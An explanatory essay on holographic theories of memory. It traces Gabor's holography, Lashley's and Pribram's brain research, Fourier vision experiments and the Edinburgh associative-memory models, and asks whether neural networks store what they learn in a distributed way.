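# Holographic memory and distributed representations in neural networks: does function approximation alone produce them?

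## Local storage, distributed storage and function approximation

Holographic memory is a theory of how brains store memories, named after the hologram. A hologram is a photographic plate that spreads a picture so widely that a piece of the plate can still show the whole scene. In the 1960s several scientists suggested that brain tissue might store memories the same way. Gabor (1971), who invented holography, explained in *Holography, 1948-1971* that they suggested this because injury can destroy a large part of a brain without erasing every trace of a memory.

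An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units with adjustable connections, and training changes those connections until the program does some task well. Trained networks often spread what they have learned across many connections, though nobody designs them to store information as a hologram does. Is this distributed storage the property that people wanted the hologram to explain? If so, is fitting a function enough to produce it, or is something else also needed?

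### The hologram

Light is a wave, with a strength and a phase (its stage in the cycle from crest to trough and back) at every point. Photographic film responds only to brightness, so an ordinary photograph loses the phase. In 1947 Gabor, who was trying to improve the electron microscope, thought of adding a second, undisturbed beam as a reference for the phase. Two equal waves give four times the brightness of one where they arrive in step, and cancel where they arrive exactly out of step. The resulting interference pattern of light and dark therefore records phase as well as strength.

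Leith and Upatnieks, two researchers at the University of Michigan, made the method famous. *Wavefront Reconstruction Photography* described their set-up in 1965. Laser light falls on an object, which scatters some of it onto a plate. A second beam, the reference beam, bypasses the object and meets the plate at an angle, and the plate records the pattern that the scattered light and the reference beam make together. The developed plate shows only grain to the eye. But when the reference beam alone shines on it, the pattern bends the light into a copy of the wave that came from the object, and a viewer looking through the plate sees the object in three dimensions.

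Leith and Upatnieks also lit small patches of a hologram, each about 3 millimetres across. Each patch showed the whole object, a toy tank, but only from one viewpoint; one patch showed it from below, another from above. Gabor wrote that a fragment gives back the whole object "only with more noise", but he attached two conditions that popular accounts tend to drop. The fragment must be large enough to contain the object's diffraction pattern, the pattern that light makes after bending around the object. Light from every point of the object must also reach every point of the plate. Rough objects scatter light widely enough on their own, while a flat transparency needs a sheet of frosted glass behind it. Gabor's early holograms had no diffuser, and the information was stored in a small area of the plate.

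One plate can also hold several pictures. Leith and Upatnieks stored twelve in one emulsion by tilting the reference beam to a new angle for each exposure, and by 1971, according to Gabor, people could fit 100 or even 300 printed pages into the area that one page would take in ordinary photography. The reference beam can also come from an object. If light from two objects makes the pattern together, light from one of them will later bring back the other. The plate therefore works as an associative memory, which returns a stored item when given a related item or a fragment of it. This interested people who studied brains, though Gabor was more cautious and thought the likeness to human memory lay in the function, "but certainly not" in the structure.

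### The Fourier transform

Much of the mathematics of holography, and of the brain theories that borrowed from it, uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies, each with a strength and a phase. For example, a sound that lasts four moments and consists of one click at the start (4, 0, 0, 0) is exactly the sum of a constant and two waves.

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
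|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, strength 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow wave, strength 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Fast wave, strength 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the click comes one moment later, the strengths stay at 1, 2 and 1, but the two waves shift by one moment, which is a change of phase. A listener could tell from the strengths alone that there was a click, but not when it happened.

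A Fourier code spreads the click, which occupied one moment, across every wave, but some parts of the code are better substitutes for the whole than others. If the fast wave is lost, the constant and the slow wave sum to 3, 1, −1, 1, which is a smeared click with its peak still in the right place. If only the fast wave survives, the result is 1, −1, 1, −1. A click at moment 3 has exactly the same fast wave, so it can't be distinguished from the original click.

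Willshaw's Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (1971), used the fact that when laser light passes through a perfect lens, the light field in one focal plane is the Fourier transform of the field in the other. A plate in the right position therefore records the waves that make up a picture rather than the picture itself.

### Networks that approximate functions

A function is a rule that assigns an output to each input, such as a price to a house or a label to a photograph. A function approximator is a system with adjustable numbers, and fitting it means changing those numbers until its outputs come close to those of the target function. In a neural network, the main adjustable numbers are the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units.

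The smallest case has one weight. Suppose the output is the weight times the input, the weight starts at 1, and the target output is 6 when the input is 2. The output is 2, so the error is 4. Training multiplies the error by the input and by a small step size, say 0.1, and adds the result, 0.8, to the weight. The output rises to 3.6. Repeating this step brings the weight towards 3 and the error towards zero.

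Real networks put layers of units between input and output. Pareschi (2026), in *From Horner's rule to neural networks*, writes each layer as

*z* = σ(*Wx* + *b*),

where *x* is the list of numbers coming in, *W* the table of weights, *b* a set of shifts, and σ a simple bend applied to each result, for instance "replace negative numbers by zero". The output is then a weighted sum of the numbers in the last such layer. To find how much each weight contributed to the error, a procedure called backpropagation works backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus, and every weight moves a little in the direction that reduces the error.

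The layers in between are called hidden layers because the training data do not specify what their units should do. For example, a network can strip the sign from a number using two hidden units. One passes on *x* when *x* is positive, the other passes on −*x* when *x* is negative, and the output adds them. For an input of −3, the hidden units hold 0 and 3, and the output is 3. Doubling the weights into the hidden units and halving the weights out of them gives hidden values of 0 and 6 but the same output, which is the only one of these values that the training data specify.

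Pareschi contrasts training a neural network with older methods of curve fitting, in which a person chooses the functions to combine in advance (powers of *x*, for example) and the data determine only how much of each to use. Training a network also adjusts the functions themselves.

### Storage in weights, representation in activity

Willshaw's thesis defines a local store as one in which each location helps store only one message. Ordinary computer memory is local. In a distributed store, a location may help store more than one message, so the record of one can distort the record of another. Engineers call this interference cross-talk. Willshaw applied the same distinction to brains, treating synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, as the locations.

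This definition covers only sharing. The term "distributed storage" usually also implies that each item uses many places. Together, the two conditions make it impossible to point to the spot where an item is stored.

Function approximation is compatible with both local and distributed storage. For example, a curve that takes the values 2, 3 and 6 at *x* = 1, 2 and 3 can be built in at least two ways. One is to add three tent-shaped functions, each with height 1 at its own point and zero at the other two, multiplied by 2, 3 and 6. Another is to use the polynomial 3 − 2*x* + *x*². Setting the middle tent's coefficient to zero changes the values to 2, 0 and 6, so only one item is lost. Deleting the polynomial's *x*² term changes them to 1, −1 and −3, which are all wrong. The tents store each item locally, while each of the polynomial's coefficients contributes to all three items. Both fit the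 data exactly, so the choice between them depends on something else, in this case whoever picked the functions to combine. A network with more weights than data points generally has many exact fits too, and its training procedure has to arrive at one of them.

Weights stay in place between uses, but activity, the momentary values of the units, changes with the input, and "distributed" has a separate meaning for activity. In the much-cited 1986 chapter *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart called a representation local if one unit stands for each thing, and distributed if a pattern of activity over many units stands for each thing and each unit takes part in representing many things. On their account, a memory that is not active does not exist anywhere as a pattern. The network can re-create the pattern because its connection strengths have changed to allow that,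 and each strength helps to store many patterns.

A system can have distributed activity but local storage, or the reverse. A computer sends the letter A along its wires as a pattern of ones and zeros, and it uses the same wires for many other letters, so the activity is distributed. But each memory cell belongs to only one stored letter. A network that sorts photographs may have one output unit per category, which is a local representation, while all the categories share the weights of its earlier layers.

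### Five properties under one word

By the 1980s the vocabulary had become loose. The computer scientist Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, used "holographic" for any model in which all units encode each concept, whether or not it had anything to do with optics, and complained that people said "distributed representation" even where just two units helped to code a concept. The philosopher Tim van Gelder later pulled two of the meanings apart. In the summary of LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, a representation can be "extended", with many units for one item, or it can be "superposed", with several items on the same resources. For the hologram and its rivals a finer division helps:

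1. Items share places: a single weight, synapse or patch of plate serves several of them.
2. Each item occupies many places.
3. Performance degrades gracefully: damage weakens everything a little and does not delete single items.
4. Every sufficiently large part holds a blurred version of the whole.
5. The code consists of Fourier components, so that each place records something about a wave and not about a point in the original.

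A plate that holds many diffuse pictures, recorded through a lens as Willshaw described, has all five properties. Holographic storage in the strict sense requires sharing, spread and a blurred version of the whole in every large part, but not the Fourier code.

People most readily take resistance to damage as a sign of a hologram, but it is also the easiest property to get by other means. A file with a backup on a second disk survives the loss of either disk, though each location still serves only one file. Willshaw noted that such copies take extra storage space. Feldman applied the same idea to brains. He put the daily loss at roughly 100,000 of 100 billion neurons, which seems to rule out a theory that gives each concept a single neuron of its own, and answered that three or five neurons per concept would be enough. By those figures, about 3% of neurons die in eighty years. If the deaths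 fall at random, a concept with five neurons has roughly a one in fifty million chance of losing them all. This is not graceful degradation, though, because an item stays intact until its last copy is lost and then disappears completely.

A magnetic resonance scanner records a Fourier code for a single image, so no items share the code. It measures the Fourier components of a slice of the body, and the *k-Space tutorial* explains that every point of this raw data contains part of the information for the complete image. How much of the image a part of the data preserves depends on which part it is. According to *Super resolution using sparse sampling at portable ultra-low field MR*, keeping only the low frequencies leaves the whole slice visible but blurry, whereas high frequencies keep the sharp edges and may sacrifice contrast.

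The polynomial has sharing and spread but not graceful degradation, since one missing coefficient ruined all three answers. A network can also degrade gracefully without having the whole in every part. It could lose a tenth of its weights and perform almost as well, even though that tenth alone would compute nothing useful. Experiments that remove a small part of a network and measure the effect are therefore evidence about graceful degradation, the third property in the list, but much weaker evidence about the fourth. As for the Fourier code, Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969), in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, argued early on that other devices could improve on the features that made the hologram attractive as a model of memory.

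On the holographic view, which the neuroscientist Karl Pribram did most to promote, brains resist damage because they store memories as wave interference patterns. On a rival view, waves are unnecessary because any network that learns to approximate a function will spread what it learns over shared units and weights, which makes it resistant to damage. On a third view, the function does not determine how the network stores what it learns, so any spreading must have some further cause, such as the training procedure, the size of the network or the data.

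## The case that the brain stores memories like a hologram

The holographic theory of memory grew out of experiments on rats. Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, studied memory and the brain for 33 years and spent much of that time looking for the engram, the physical trace that a memory leaves.

### Lashley's search for the engram

Lashley tested whether each habit is stored in its own small area of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. If so, destroying that area would remove the habit and leave the others intact. He trained rats, destroyed part of the cortex and tested them again. *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* (Lashley, 1926) describes a series of these experiments on more than 150 rats. Each rat had to choose between a compartment lit by a small lamp, which led to food, and a dark one, where it got a shock. Training continued at ten trials a day until the rat made thirty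 correct choices in a row.

Lashley then destroyed part of the visual area, at the back of the cortex, and measured how much retraining each rat needed. Rats that had lost more tissue had forgotten more, and the correlation was high. He knew roughly how much he had removed from each animal, which might have influenced how he retrained it. His only check was five rats whose injuries he had greatly misjudged. Their behaviour fitted the damage he found after their deaths, not the damage he had expected.

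In a 1920 study, Lashley destroyed between 15% and 50% of the cortex in rats and found that they still learned a motor habit at the normal rate, wherever the damage lay. Larger losses seemed to slow them down. His 1929 book, *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence*, extended the work to mazes. Errors rose with the amount of cortex lost, and rose more steeply in harder mazes, while the location of the damage made little difference. Lashley used "equipotentiality" to mean the ability of one part of an area to do the work of another. The companion idea is mass action, which W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* describes as a loss of efficiency in proportion to the extent of the injury.

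Looking back in 1950, Lashley drew two conclusions, which *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) summarizes. Memories are spread through a functional area of the cortex rather than being stored at one point, and a memory trace is not an isolated connection between an input and an output. He had still found no direct evidence of what the trace was. The encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)* quotes him as writing that he sometimes felt "that the necessary conclusion is that learning is just not possible".

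Critics explained the rats' results differently. Walter Hunter, another American psychologist, objected in 1930 that a rat in a maze can use several senses. A small injury may take away one sense, and the rat gets by on the rest, but a large injury takes away several. Errors would then rise with the size of the injury even if each sense had its own memory store. The brightness task is less open to this objection, because Lashley checked that the rats were not following heat, smell or sound. But he acknowledged that damage to the visual area can leave blind patches, so a rat with a larger injury may do worse because it sees less.

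Purely local storage would also produce mass action if a habit has many parts. Suppose a maze has 20 turns and a rat stores each turn in its own speck of cortex, with the specks scattered at random. Removing a tenth of the cortex would erase about two turns, and removing half would erase about ten, wherever the surgeon cut. The total number of errors would rise smoothly with the damage, so a total error count can't distinguish this from distributed storage. An experimenter would have to find out whether the rat had lost some turns completely and kept the others, or had become a little worse at all of them.

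Lashley's results count against the idea that a habit is stored in one small spot. They don't show whether it is stored in many spots because the brain keeps copies, because the habit has many parts, or because many memories share the same tissue.

### Van Heerden and Pribram

Lashley had thought of interference by 1942, five years before Gabor thought of the hologram. Smith (2003), in *Pribram's Holonomic Theory of Memory*, quotes a passage, based on a 1942 paper, in which Lashley compared excitation spreading through the cortex to waves on a liquid disturbed at several points.

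The physicist Pieter van Heerden was the first to propose a holographic memory for the brain, in 1963. By his estimate, a brain that stored one bit of information per second over a lifetime would need some 30 billion elementary operations per second to make use of it. This seemed impossible until he considered optics, where light passing through a hologram compares a picture with everything stored there at once. In a 1970 letter, reprinted in Pribram's *Languages of the Brain* (1971), he explained how nerve cells might do the same. If each cell connects to a few neighbours and passes on any signal it receives, signals will travel through the network much as a wave travels through an elastic solid. If frequent use also makes a cell permanently better at passing signals on, the network will work as a three-dimensional hologram that can store about as many items of information as it has cells.

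Karl Pribram had trained as a neurosurgeon and ran a laboratory at Stanford. In an account published by the Pari Center, he recalled that a colleague revising a psychology textbook asked him what was known about the brain's role in perception, and he replied that he was dissatisfied with the existing knowledge. He published his own holographic hypothesis in 1966, presented it to a wide audience in *Scientific American* in 1969, and developed it at length in his 1971 book.

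In Pribram's theory, the hologram is a pattern of slow voltage changes across brain tissue, rather than a pattern of nerve impulses. An impulse is all or nothing, but when it reaches a synapse, the voltage on the far side rises or falls by degrees. Impulses that arrive at many neighbouring synapses together therefore create a pattern of these changes. Cells also inhibit their neighbours, so the voltage at one point depends on what is arriving around it. Pribram argued that patterns from two or more sources interfere where they meet, as the two beams do at a holographic plate, and that information about the input spreads over the whole resulting pattern.

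A memory has to last longer than the brain's voltage patterns, so Pribram suggested that repeated patterns might gradually bring order to protein or lipid molecules, making the tissue respond more easily to the same pattern later. He acknowledged that this was speculation. To recall a memory, the brain would then only have to repeat the original pattern, or an essential part of it, and would not need to keep track of where the memory was stored.

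The hologram appealed to Pribram because it resists damage and can hold several scenes at once, as he wrote in the 1969 article that Smith quotes. The book added that holograms have a large capacity, since people had stored some ten billion bits in a cubic centimetre of holographic material. In a 1977 preface, Pribram wrote that neural processing with the mathematics of holography "would account for the distributed nature of the memory store".

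Pribram set limits from the start that later retellings often left out. Information spreads only through regions where the input sets up a reasonably stable pattern, and "it does not follow that memory is distributed belter skelter" over the brain. The brain waves that scalp electrodes pick up are probably not the hologram, because they are too long to carry much information. Pribram cared that the same equations should describe both holography and the brain's processing. The theory does not need physical waves, since a computer can calculate a hologram. He also conceded that nobody had the measurements to say how much information a neural hologram could hold.

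Pribram's evidence that the equations matched came from 1965 work by Rodieck, who measured how a cell in the retina responded to a small spot of light at each position and found that adding up these responses predicted the cell's response to a larger shape. This kind of weighted sum over neighbouring points is called a convolution. Convolutions appear in the theory of holograms, but they also describe how an out-of-focus lens blurs a picture. Each point of a blurred photograph mixes light from a small neighbourhood, so if the left half is cut off, it can't be recovered from the right half. Additive responses in the retina are therefore compatible with holographic storage but are not evidence for it.

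In several of the book's other arguments, Pribram challenges the reader to think of a better mechanism. People who return to an old neighbourhood suddenly remember shops and doorways that had seemed forgotten, and he asked what could explain this better than holographic recall. But other associative memories, already known by then, can also complete a pattern from a fragment. Patients with injuries to the visual cortex provided stronger evidence. Besides the expected blind patch, they had subtler trouble in the rest of their visual field, where contours faded faster and motion was harder to see. This resembles a torn hologram, which should give a poorer picture everywhere. However, Pribram himself attributed the symptoms to a loss of inhibition between cells, and inhibition can affect what a person currently sees without being where memories are stored.

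The sharpest early criticism came from Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, who had proposed a memory that did not use holography. In 1969 they asked how the brain could "Fourier-analyse the incoming signals with sufficient accuracy". In their reply to van Heerden they added that many nerve cells do not respond in proportion to their input, although a medium for simple waves must, and that nobody had found a steady rhythmic source in the brain to act as the laser. They also noted that the cortex has 10,000 to 100,000 synapses for every nerve cell, so a memory that changed synapses could hold far more than one that changed whole cells.

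### Fourier components in vision

Pribram thought that research on vision was answering the first of these criticisms. In *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, Campbell and Robson (1968) studied how people see gratings, or parallel light and dark stripes. A grating's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark stripe pairs per degree of the visual field. Brightness changes smoothly between stripes in a sine-wave grating and abruptly in a square-wave grating. The observer, who was always Campbell or Robson, adjusted the contrast until the stripes were barely visible.

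A square wave is the sum of a sine wave of the same frequency, called the fundamental, and weaker sine waves at three times that frequency, five times, and so on. The fundamental has 4/π, or about 1.273, times the contrast of the square wave itself. If a sine-wave grating becomes visible at a contrast of 1%, and only the fundamental matters, a square-wave grating should become visible at about 0.79%. Measured sensitivity to square-wave gratings was 1.280 times that to sine-wave gratings, with a standard error of 0.025. The ratio stayed close to the prediction for all but the broadest stripes, where the weaker waves were themselves easy to see.

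A chance match was less likely in the second test. Near the limit of visibility, a fine square-wave grating looked identical to a sine-wave one. Campbell and Robson raised the contrast of both until the observer could tell them apart. If the visual system handles each component separately, this should happen when the square wave's component at three times the fundamental frequency becomes strong enough to be visible alone. That component has a third of the fundamental's strength, so shifting the sine-wave threshold curve by a factor of three in both frequency and contrast should predict the whole curve of results. The results fit this prediction very well. With eight stripe pairs per degree, the contrast had to reach about 40 times the threshold before the two gratings looked different. For a saw-tooth pattern, whose first extra component has twice the fundamental frequency, the observer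 noticed the difference at 0.99 times the predicted contrast.

Campbell and Robson concluded that the visual system has many separate channels, each sensitive to a limited range of spatial frequencies. Blakemore and Campbell supported this in 1969 with recordings from the scalp, which Pribram describes. After a person had stared at a bold grating for a minute, the brain's response to a faint grating of the same frequency could no longer be distinguished from noise. Staring affected only nearby frequencies, within about an octave (a doubling). Blakemore and Campbell also suggested that the brain could use such channels to recognize a letter at any size by storing the ratios between its spatial frequencies. When the letter moves closer, all its frequencies fall by the same factor, so the ratios stay the same. Turning a letter on its side changes the orientations of its components, and they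 noted that people cope much less well with a change of orientation than with a change of size.

These experiments inferred the channels from what people saw. In 1979, Karen De Valois, Russell De Valois and E. William Yund tested single cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Many of these cells respond best to stripes at one particular angle, and neuroscientists had usually described them as detectors of lines or edges. A checkerboard can help show whether the cells respond to edges or to Fourier components, because its edges are horizontal and vertical but its strongest Fourier components are two diagonal gratings. You can see these diagonals by squinting at a chessboard until the squares blur. If each square is 1 centimetre wide, the diagonal stripes repeat every 1.41 centimetres, while an ordinary grating with bars of the same width as the squares repeats every 2 centimetres.

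A cell that prefers vertical stripes should prefer an upright checkerboard if it responds to edges, and a checkerboard turned by 45 degrees if it responds to Fourier components. The cells' preferred angle shifted by 45 degrees, and their preferred square size matched the spacing of the diagonal stripes, not the width of the squares.

The result ruled out a simple edge detector, but a cell does not need to calculate a Fourier transform to behave this way. It could just add up the light falling in a long narrow strip. On an upright checkerboard, a vertical strip covers alternating black and white squares, which cancel out. When the board is turned by 45 degrees, the strip can cover a line of same-coloured squares that touch at their corners, so the cell responds strongly. Movshon, Thompson and Tolhurst tested how far such adding-up explains the responses of "simple" cells in the cat's cortex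 in *Spatial Summation in the Receptive Fields of Simple Cells*. The sensitivity profile they measured with thin bars largely matched the one they calculated from responses to gratings, so those cells could be described equally well as bar detectors or frequency filters.

### Many small holograms

A cell in the visual cortex responds only to light in a small patch of the visual field, its receptive field. A component of a true Fourier transform extends over the entire scene, so no such cell can measure one, and a set of these cells does not amount to a Fourier transform of the scene. Campbell and Robson had themselves noted that a channel's selectivity is limited by the area over which it adds up light. To distinguish two similar frequencies, a cell needs a receptive field that covers enough stripes for the two patterns to drift out of step. Webster and De Valois (1985), in *Relationship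 between spatial-frequency and orientation tuning of striate-cortex cells*, found that the average cell responded over a range of about 1.4 octaves, so the highest frequency in the range was more than two and a half times the lowest. Legge (1976), in *Adaptation to a spatial impulse*, tested Fourier models of vision with a stimulus that contains all spatial frequencies, and also proposed a model based on receptive fields.

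Pribram accepted the point and changed the mathematics. The word "holonomic", his name for the revised theory, was in the title of an article of his by 1975, and he developed the theory further in works such as Pribram (1982), *Localization and distribution of function in the brain*, an article with Carlton in 1986 and a chapter in 1990. In place of endless waves it uses Gabor functions, which Gabor had introduced in 1946, before he invented holography. In one dimension such a function is

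*g*(*x*) = exp(−*x*²/2*s*²) · cos(2π*fx*),

where *f* is the frequency of a wave and *s* the width of a bell-shaped window that fades the wave out on both sides. A wide window gives a precise frequency but a vague position, and a narrow window gives the reverse. Gabor functions describe the receptive fields of many cells in the visual cortex fairly well. (Networks trained on photographs often develop similar filters, so the shape by itself is no sign of a hologram.) On the revised theory the brain contains many small holograms, each in a local web of synapses and dendrites, the branching fibres on which nerve cells receive their input.

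This gives up much of the claim that every part holds the whole. For example, a signal might consist of a click followed by seven moments of silence. A Fourier transform of the whole signal spreads the click over waves that each span all eight moments. If the first four moments and the last four are transformed separately, the click is spread over only the first set of waves, and every number in the second set is zero. Damaging the second set then leaves the click intact, while losing the first set deletes it. Gabor windows have soft edges and overlap, so a close neighbour may keep a trace of the click, but a distant one keeps nothing. This kind of storage is therefore distributed within each patch but not across the whole signal.

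Pribram could fairly reply that he had never claimed more. His 1971 book limited the spread of information to certain regions, and according to Closer to Truth's *Pribram's Holonomic Brain Theory*, he explicitly rejected the inference that it must spread over the entire brain. The publisher's summary of Pribram (1991), *Brain and Perception*, lists both distributed and localized processes among its main themes.

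But the smaller the holograms are, the less they help explain how memories survive large injuries, which is why people proposed them. A cell's dendrites usually span from a fraction of a millimetre to about a millimetre of cortex, while Lashley's rats had lost up to half of their cortex. An injury that large destroys thousands of small holograms entirely, so it doesn't matter that each could have survived minor damage. If a memory survives such an injury, then either the brain stored it in many patches or something connects the patches so that the remaining ones can make up for those lost. In both cases, the memory survives because of how the patches are arranged, and that arrangement need not be holographic.

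The experiments with gratings and checkerboards recorded activity while an animal or a person looked at a pattern, so they are evidence about how cells represent a picture at that moment, not how synapses store it afterwards. A Fourier code does not require stored items to share locations, as the magnetic resonance scanner illustrates. To argue from frequency channels to a holographic memory, one must also show that many memories share the same synapses and that a sufficiently large part of the tissue retains a blurred version of them all. The vision experiments were not designed to test either claim.

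By 1986 Feldman saw much of the work on holographic models as research into the general properties of neural networks, which he considered important in its own right. He rejected both the theory that brains encode concepts in a fully distributed way and the opposite theory that each concept has one neuron.

The word "holographic" is also often used for a much broader idea. The physicist David Bohm proposed that the familiar world of separate objects unfolds from a deeper order in which everything is enfolded in everything else. In the 1980s, popular books combined this with Pribram's work into a "holographic paradigm" of mind and universe. Pribram took an interest in Bohm's philosophy, but the claim that memories in the cortex share synapses does not depend on it, and evidence for either idea does not support the other.

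### Pietsch's salamanders

Paul Pietsch, an anatomist at Indiana University, set out to refute the holographic theory, which holds that memories have no fixed place in the brain. He reasoned that if the brain depends on the arrangement of its parts, rearranging them should scramble the animal's behaviour. He operated on salamander larvae, which survive brain surgery well. By his account in *Shufflebrain* (1981), he rotated, exchanged, removed and added pieces of brain, but left in place the lowest part, which keeps the animal alive. The salamanders still attacked and ate worms, and Pietsch came to believe the theory.

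One explanation was that any living brain tissue might restore feeding. To test this, Pietsch transplanted brain tissue from a frog tadpole, which feeds mainly on plants, into a salamander he called Punky. The salamander did not attack worms. Feeding apparently depended on the kind of brain tissue, though not on its arrangement.

The experiments were good evidence that a larval salamander can feed without the normal layout of its brain. They were much weaker evidence about memory, because a salamander does not have to learn to attack worms. Salamanders also regrow nerve fibres, so the pieces may have formed useful new connections after the operation. And moving a piece of brain doesn't necessarily destroy what is stored in it. If someone shuffles the drawers of a filing cabinet, each file is still in one drawer, and a clerk who can read the labels will find it. To test holographic storage,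 researchers would have to teach the animals several distinct habits, remove different large parts of the brain from different animals, and check whether every animal kept a weakened form of every habit.

Other work on amphibians showed that arrangement can matter a great deal for some behaviour. In the 1940s Roger Sperry cut the optic nerves of newts and frogs and turned their eyes upside down. The nerve fibres grew back to their old places in the brain, so the animals saw the world inverted. They snapped at the ground when a fly was overhead, and did not learn to correct the mistake.

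## How a holographic memory works, and the simpler memories that replaced it

At Edinburgh in the late 1960s, the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had turned to studying the mind, and his student David Willshaw calculated how well a hologram would work as a memory. The calculation doesn't depend on whether brains contain holograms. Their holographic memory could recall a signal, but with a lot of noise. With Buneman, they then designed simpler memories that need no waves and recall more accurately.

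### The equations of recall

A complex number can represent both the strength and the phase of light at a point on the plate. Multiplying two such numbers multiplies their strengths and adds their phases. A bar over a letter means the same wave with the sign of its phase reversed, so if *A* has a phase of 30°, *Ā* has a phase of −30°.

When light from two objects, *A* and *B*, falls on the plate together, the plate records the brightness of the sum:

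|*A* + *B*|² = |*A*|² + |*B*|² + *AB̄* + *ĀB*.

Now take object *A* away and light the developed plate with *B* alone. The plate multiplies *B* by what it recorded, which gives

*B*(|*A*|² + |*B*|²) + *A*|*B*|² + *ĀB*².

The first term is *B*'s own light passing through. The second is the wave from the missing object, *A*, and it is a faithful copy if *B* is about equally bright all over the plate. Suppose that at some point *A* has a phase of 30° and *B* a phase of 50°. The recorded term *AB̄* has a phase of 30 − 50 = −20°. When *B*'s light shines on the plate again, it adds 50°, which restores *A*'s original phase of 30°. This works at every point, whatever the two phases are. The third term has a phase of 2 × 50 − 30 = 70°, which belongs to neither object, and Willshaw treated it as noise.

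A plate that holds a second pair of objects also contains the term *A*₂*B̄*₂. Light from *B*₁ turns this term into *A*₂*B̄*₂*B*₁. The phases of *B̄*₂ and *B*₁ do not cancel, so *A*₂ comes out scrambled. This cross-talk grows with every pair added.

A single picture can also supply both waves. If a lens forms the Fourier transform of a transparency at the plate, the plate records the picture's power spectrum, the squared strength of each wave component without its phase. With the developed plate back in position and part of the transparency covered, a second lens still projects the whole picture onto a screen, slightly blurred. The uncovered part serves as *B* and the covered part as *A*.

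### The Holophone

In 1968 Longuet-Higgins described the Holophone, a device that does the same with sound. It is a bank of resonators, each responding to a narrow range of frequencies, like a tuning fork. They share one input and one output, and each has its own amplifier. To record a signal, the device turns up each amplifier in proportion to the energy its resonator received, so the amplifier settings hold the signal's power spectrum. If someone later plays in a fragment of the signal, the Holophone plays the rest, starting where the fragment stops.

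This works because a power spectrum is the Fourier transform of the signal's autocorrelation, which measures how well the signal matches itself at each delay. In effect, the Holophone compares the fragment with the stored signal at every position and plays the signal from each one, louder where the match is better. The match is perfect at the right position, so the correct continuation is loudest. Every other position adds a fainter copy at the wrong time.

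Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins estimated how much noise these copies make. Suppose the signal is a random series of *N* numbers, each +1 or −1, and the fragment has *L* of them. At the right position the match is *L*. At a wrong position it is the sum of *L* random +1s and −1s, which is typically about √*L* in size. There are about *N* wrong positions, so the total noise power is about *NL*, compared with *L*² for the signal. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore *L*/*N*, the length of the fragment divided by the length of everything stored, which can't exceed 1 because the fragment is part of what is stored.

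In a simulation with one signal of 801 numbers and a fragment of 200, the predicted ratio was 0.250 and the measured ratio was 0.252. At that ratio, the noise is twice the size of the signal, and about three in ten of the recalled numbers would have the wrong sign. With ten signals of 151 numbers each, a fragment of 106 gave a ratio of only about 0.05.

Van Heerden, who had first proposed a holographic memory for the brain, disputed the claim that holographic memories recall poorly. He had calculated that a hologram of 300 books could in theory locate any line instantly, and that no other method could more than double its signal-to-noise ratio. The Edinburgh group answered that locating a fragment is a different task from reconstructing what belongs with it. Van Heerden's own formula agreed with theirs for reconstruction. The Holophone is also much better at recognition than at recall. If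 it records a short segment followed by a sharp click, it will click whenever that segment occurs in a longer signal.

Willshaw found that most of the noise disappears if the memory also records how each frequency relates to every other. The signal-to-noise ratio then becomes *L*/(*R* − 1), where *R* is the number of stored signals. For the ten signals above, it would rise from a theoretical 0.07 to about 12. But the memory then needs 151² = 22,801 numbers instead of 151, and the user must know which part of the signal the fragment came from. Both versions also need many resonators that stay precisely in tune, and the Holophone fails if the fragment's tempo differs from that of the stored signal.

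### Pinholes and switches

Gabor had pointed out that any device that correlates two patterns, by comparing them at every possible shift, can imitate a Fourier hologram. The Edinburgh group's Correlograph does this with pinholes in black cards. Suppose card A has two holes and card B has three. Light that passes through both cards and a lens makes six spots on a third card, and the experimenter punches a hole at each spot. To recall A, the experimenter shines light back through the third card and B. Eighteen rays pass through the six holes and then B's three. Six of these retrace their original paths and land where A had its holes, three at each. The other twelve land elsewhere. A detector that ignores any spot with fewer than three rays will therefore find A without the noise, barring coincidences.

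The hologram and the Holophone have no such threshold. They are linear devices, so whatever noise arises in recall goes straight to the output.

Like a hologram, the Correlograph can recall a shifted A from a shifted B, because each hole in the third card records only the offset between a hole in A and a hole in B. But many pairs of holes have the same offset and must share a place on the card. The Associative Net, which Willshaw and colleagues introduced in the same 1969 paper, cannot recall shifted patterns but has far more storage space.

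In the Net, input lines cross output lines, with an on-off switch at each crossing. To store a pair of patterns, the Net activates the input lines of one and the output lines of the other, and turns on every switch where two active lines cross. A switch that is already on stays on. In recall, each active input line sends a pulse through every switch along it that is on. An output line fires only if it receives as many pulses as there are active input lines.

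Willshaw and colleagues gave an example with eight lines each way and four stored pairs:

| Input lines | Stored output lines | Recalled output lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 6, 7 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1, 5, 7 | 1, 5, 7 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 2, 3, 6 | 2, 3, 6 |
| 1, 3, 7 | 3, 4, 8 | 3, 4, 8 |

Half of the 64 switches are on. The one mistake, output line 3 in the first row, comes from cross-talk. The third pair turned on the switch from input 2 to output 3, and the fourth pair turned on the switches from inputs 1 and 3 to the same output. When inputs 1, 2 and 3 are active together, output 3 receives three pulses through switches that the first pair did not turn on.

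How much can such a net hold? Let there be *N* lines each way, *M* of them active in each pattern, and *R* random pairs. If *p* is the fraction of switches that are on, then

*R* = −(*N*²/*M*²) ln(1 − *p*).

A line that should stay silent fires by mistake with probability *p*ᴹ. Allowing about one such mistake per recall sets *M* at −log₂*N*/log₂*p*. Each recalled pattern carries roughly *M* log₂*N* bits, so multiplying by *R* and dividing by the *N*² switches gives

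bits per switch = log₂*p* · ln(1 − *p*).

This peaks at ln 2, or about 0.69, when half the switches are on. An ordinary computer memory holds one bit per switch, but it needs an address to find an item, whereas the Net needs only the item's partner.

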